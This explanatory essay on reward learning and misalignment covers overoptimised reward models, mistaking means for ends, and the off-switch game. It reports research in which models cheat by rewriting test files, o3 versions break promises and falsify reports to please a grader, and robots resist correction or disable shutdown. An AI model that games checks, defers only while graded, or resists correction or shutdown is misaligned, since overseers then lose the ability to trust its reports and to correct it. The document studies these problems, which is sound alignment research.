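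The best-of-n formula came from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Training the proxies on more comparisons raised the gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, an answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average has an expected gold score 2 points above average. The true gain is half the apparent one, but it never becomes a loss. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of error. The robot's mistake about throwing is an example,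 because it affects the behaviour with the highest predicted return.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No method can improve the average answer by more than

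σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 log N) above average, so the gain grows very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow in line with log(pM), because a larger budget adds nothing to the possible gain and leaves more room for the proxy's errors.

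In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so this test shows strongly diminishing returns but doesn't settle the exact formula. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the two larger proxies. Neither this study nor the earlier one used human judges, so neither shows how the curves would look with human judgements.

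### When a learned reward mistakes means for ends

Some errors in a learned reward would remain no matter how many comparisons people made. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that common methods of reward learning confuse these cases, because people's choices depend partly on what they expect to happen later.

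Their main example has three states, which we can adapt to a robot that puts away cups all day. The robot gets a reward of 0 per step while it waits for a used cup, which appears with probability 1/15 at each step. It gets −1 for each step it holds a cup at the cupboard door and 20 for putting the cup away, after which it waits for another. If it puts every cup away, it spends an average of 15 steps waiting, one holding the cup and one putting it away, so its average reward is (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

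Suppose the learned reward for holding the cup is 2 instead of −1, because the owner was pleased to see a cup that was about to be put away. Putting away every cup scores (20 + 2)/17 = 1.29 per step, but holding one cup forever scores 2. The robot therefore stands at the cupboard door indefinitely and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion can have this effect if the final reward is large enough and opportunities to earn it are rare enough. With the numbers above, a blend of 87% true reward and 13% value, which includes the rewards still to come, is sufficient. They also showed how comparisons can produce such a blend. Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, but the algorithm assumes they count only the rewards. If every comparison shows two single steps from the same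 state, and the comparisons link all the states, the algorithm will learn the value function instead of the reward when given unlimited data. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

Unlike with potential shaping, whose effects cancel out, the robot here collects the value of a promising state at every step it stays there.

Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, where it had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward for being near the top of the ladder, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist that earns reward each time a patient resists compulsive handwashing for a minute. It might never help the patient resist for longer, because a cured patient would stop coming. A developer who noticed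 this could correct it, but another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem.

### Why more capability can make things worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable systems with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. It compares a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network, which will probably fall over and do no harm, with a superintelligent robot that does everything it can to reach the outcomes a random network scores highest. Those outcomes may look nothing like the world we know.

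A learned reward lies between a random score and what people want. Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits of information it contains about the true reward. They prove that, under their conditions, designers would need to supply an impractically large number of bits to make a sufficiently capable system safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and can still produce valuable results.

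The theorem assumes that maximising an uninformed reward is far worse than doing nothing useful, and that the system perfectly maximises a reward that never changes. It doesn't cover training a system to imitate people's actions, because such training scores the actions themselves. Developers can therefore respond by limiting the optimisation, changing the reward during training, or using demonstrations as a further constraint.

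### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual way to limit optimisation is to penalise KL divergence from a reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward could start to fall. To use it, a designer must know the largest possible angle between the learned reward and the true one, which measures how far the two favour different behaviour. Because the rule protects against the worst case, it can stop training too early. Training slightly longer would reduce the return under one of the possible true rewards but increase it under most of the others.

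Staying close to the reference policy doesn't help if a small change is enough to exploit the reward. Suppose a language model gives a bizarre answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. A policy that gives it 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.08, although its other answers are no better than before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model. If extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies become as useful as we like. The reward models they measured appeared to be of this safer kind, but they expect future sources of reward may not be.

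### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

Another defence is to update the reward while the policy trains, as VICE and PARED do. This works against any trick that the learner uses much more often than the demonstrator does, if the discriminator's features reveal it.

A reward model trained on comparisons can also adapt without new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains it on the original comparisons, with more weight on answers the current policy is likely to give. This improved summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting can't show what people think of an answer unlike any they have judged. The method also requires the original policy's probability of giving each answer in the data.

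A discriminator has a different limitation. It rewards the learner for resembling the demonstrator, which is a disadvantage when the learner could do better.

### Using demonstrations to restrain another reward

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running tests on a piece of code. This allows a model to outperform its demonstrators, but it may also learn to exploit the checker. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a check with a discriminator in a method called VARL. The reward is

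R = (1 if the answer passes, 0 otherwise) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The discriminator and the language model train together.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on an arithmetic task in which the model had to return a solution file and an unchanged test file. The model could cheat by rewriting the tests. When they trained it only to pass the check, its cheating rate stayed above 96%, even with the KL penalties they tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. They think the KL penalties failed because they work token by token, and an answer that cheats can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one.

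VARL worked although 10% of the demonstrations, which came from the language model o4-mini, also cheated. To see how this is possible, suppose the discriminator's only input is whether an answer cheats, and half of the learner's passing answers do. An ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, almost four times as high. If the demonstrators cheated as often as the learner, both kinds of answer would score 0.5 and the discriminator would provide no protection against cheating.

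If the reward were the sum of the two parts rather than their product, an answer that cheated would still earn 1 for passing even after the discriminator had detected it. In the arithmetic task, using the sum was clearly less effective at preventing cheating.

VARL also preserved qualities that the checker did not measure. In program repair, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the changes stayed about as small as human programmers' changes. In story writing, where the checker was another language model, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the checker alone achieved a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

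The method needs both a checker and a moderate number of demonstrations. Damani and colleagues reduced the instability of adversarial training without eliminating it. As with PARED, the results also depend on which features the discriminator receives.

### Does the trained system pursue the objective at all?

Training selects behaviour that earns reward, but earning reward doesn't show what the system is pursuing. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level although only the coin earned points. A language model could likewise learn to aim for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, this model would behave exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

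*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model is "reward-seeking" to the extent that each copy's behaviour follows the preference its documents gave the grader. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

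They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
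|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. On average, later versions sided more with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the other authorities conflicted with each other, which suggests that later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents.

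To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but in three of four tests a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. The results concern unreleased versions of o3, so they don't show how often a released model would break a promise.

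Reward-seeking limits what a better reward function can achieve. A model that pursues the grader's approval may behave well when it is being graded and differently when it isn't. More varied training data might not remove this tendency, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences receives as much reward as a model with the intended goal.

### Why a system might block its own correction

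Developers need to be able to change a learned objective if they discover that it is wrong. Soares argues that a system may have a reason to prevent this even if its designers built it to keep learning. Suppose the robot currently assigns no penalty to crossing the rug, so crossing returns 8 and going round returns 6. It predicts that the owner's next answer will raise the penalty to 5, after which it will go round. By its current reward, it would then earn 2 points less per trip, or 200 less over 100 trips. If blocking the owner's answers loses it 10 points, the robot scores higher by blocking them.

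The new answer would improve the reward function, but the robot chooses its action using the old function. Programmers could try to protect the learning mechanism from changes, but Soares doubted that this protection could be trusted in a system powerful enough to understand and modify itself. He wanted a system that would give removing the mechanism a low rating even when it could remove it, and in 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for one.

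Mistaking means for ends could also make a system resist being switched off. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person whose goal is to shut the system down. If the learned reward also favours steps towards shutdown, the system may keep taking those steps without completing the shutdown, because that would end the reward.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An assistance game removes the conflict in Soares's example by giving the robot and the person the same reward function, which only the person knows. The robot treats the person's actions as evidence about that function, so a correction helps the robot pursue its own goal. These games are hard to solve, and earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to a Minecraft building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

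*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off for a return of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot proposes to cross a rug that covers the whole floor. Crossing returns 8 if the owner doesn't mind, but −12 if the rug is an heirloom with k = 20. The robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the rug is an heirloom. Crossing immediately has an expected return of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2. If the robot waits, an owner who always chooses correctly will allow the crossing when it is worth 8 and switch the robot off otherwise, which gives an expected return of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The robot therefore waits.

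The last column of this table shows what happens if the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Probability of an heirloom | Act immediately | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.68 |
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 7.92 | 7.12 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a person who sometimes errs, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

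Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the probability that the person allows the action rises with the action's value. A correction is when the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad favours deciding alone, especially if the person often overrules the robot.

### When deference ends

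The table also shows the main objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that a sufficiently confident robot stops waiting for its owner even if its confidence is mistaken. With an owner who errs 10% of the time, this happens once the robot's probability of an heirloom falls below about 7%. Not waiting may be reasonable for a better-informed robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

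For example, the robot's designer may have allowed only for k = 0 and k = 5, although k is really 20. Under both possibilities, crossing the rug is better than being switched off, so the robot learns nothing useful from the owner's decision. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as a mistake. A wrong model of how people err can have the same effect, because the robot then misreads the correction that should have shown it was wrong.

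The robot could also become confident by other means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can learn about the reward elsewhere may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore argues that deference depends on the available sources of information as well as the robot's uncertainty and its model of the person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports Garber and colleagues' finding that knowing something the person doesn't can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown.

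One reply is to make the robot's uncertainty more accurate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems may disable their own off switches. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, particularly when it has many actions to choose from.

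Others try to make deference independent of uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot a small set of separate goals, including one that preserves a working off switch. The safety goals take strict priority, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disabling the switch. The paper proves that this guarantees deference in a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the robot sees everything. The proof assumes that the robot has these goals, and developers would still have to train a robot that does.

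*The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's proposal to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, and calls it the strongest available reply to the paper's own argument. Such training might produce a system that reliably accepts correction. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the system might instead learn that its grader rewards deference, and defer only while it expects to be graded.
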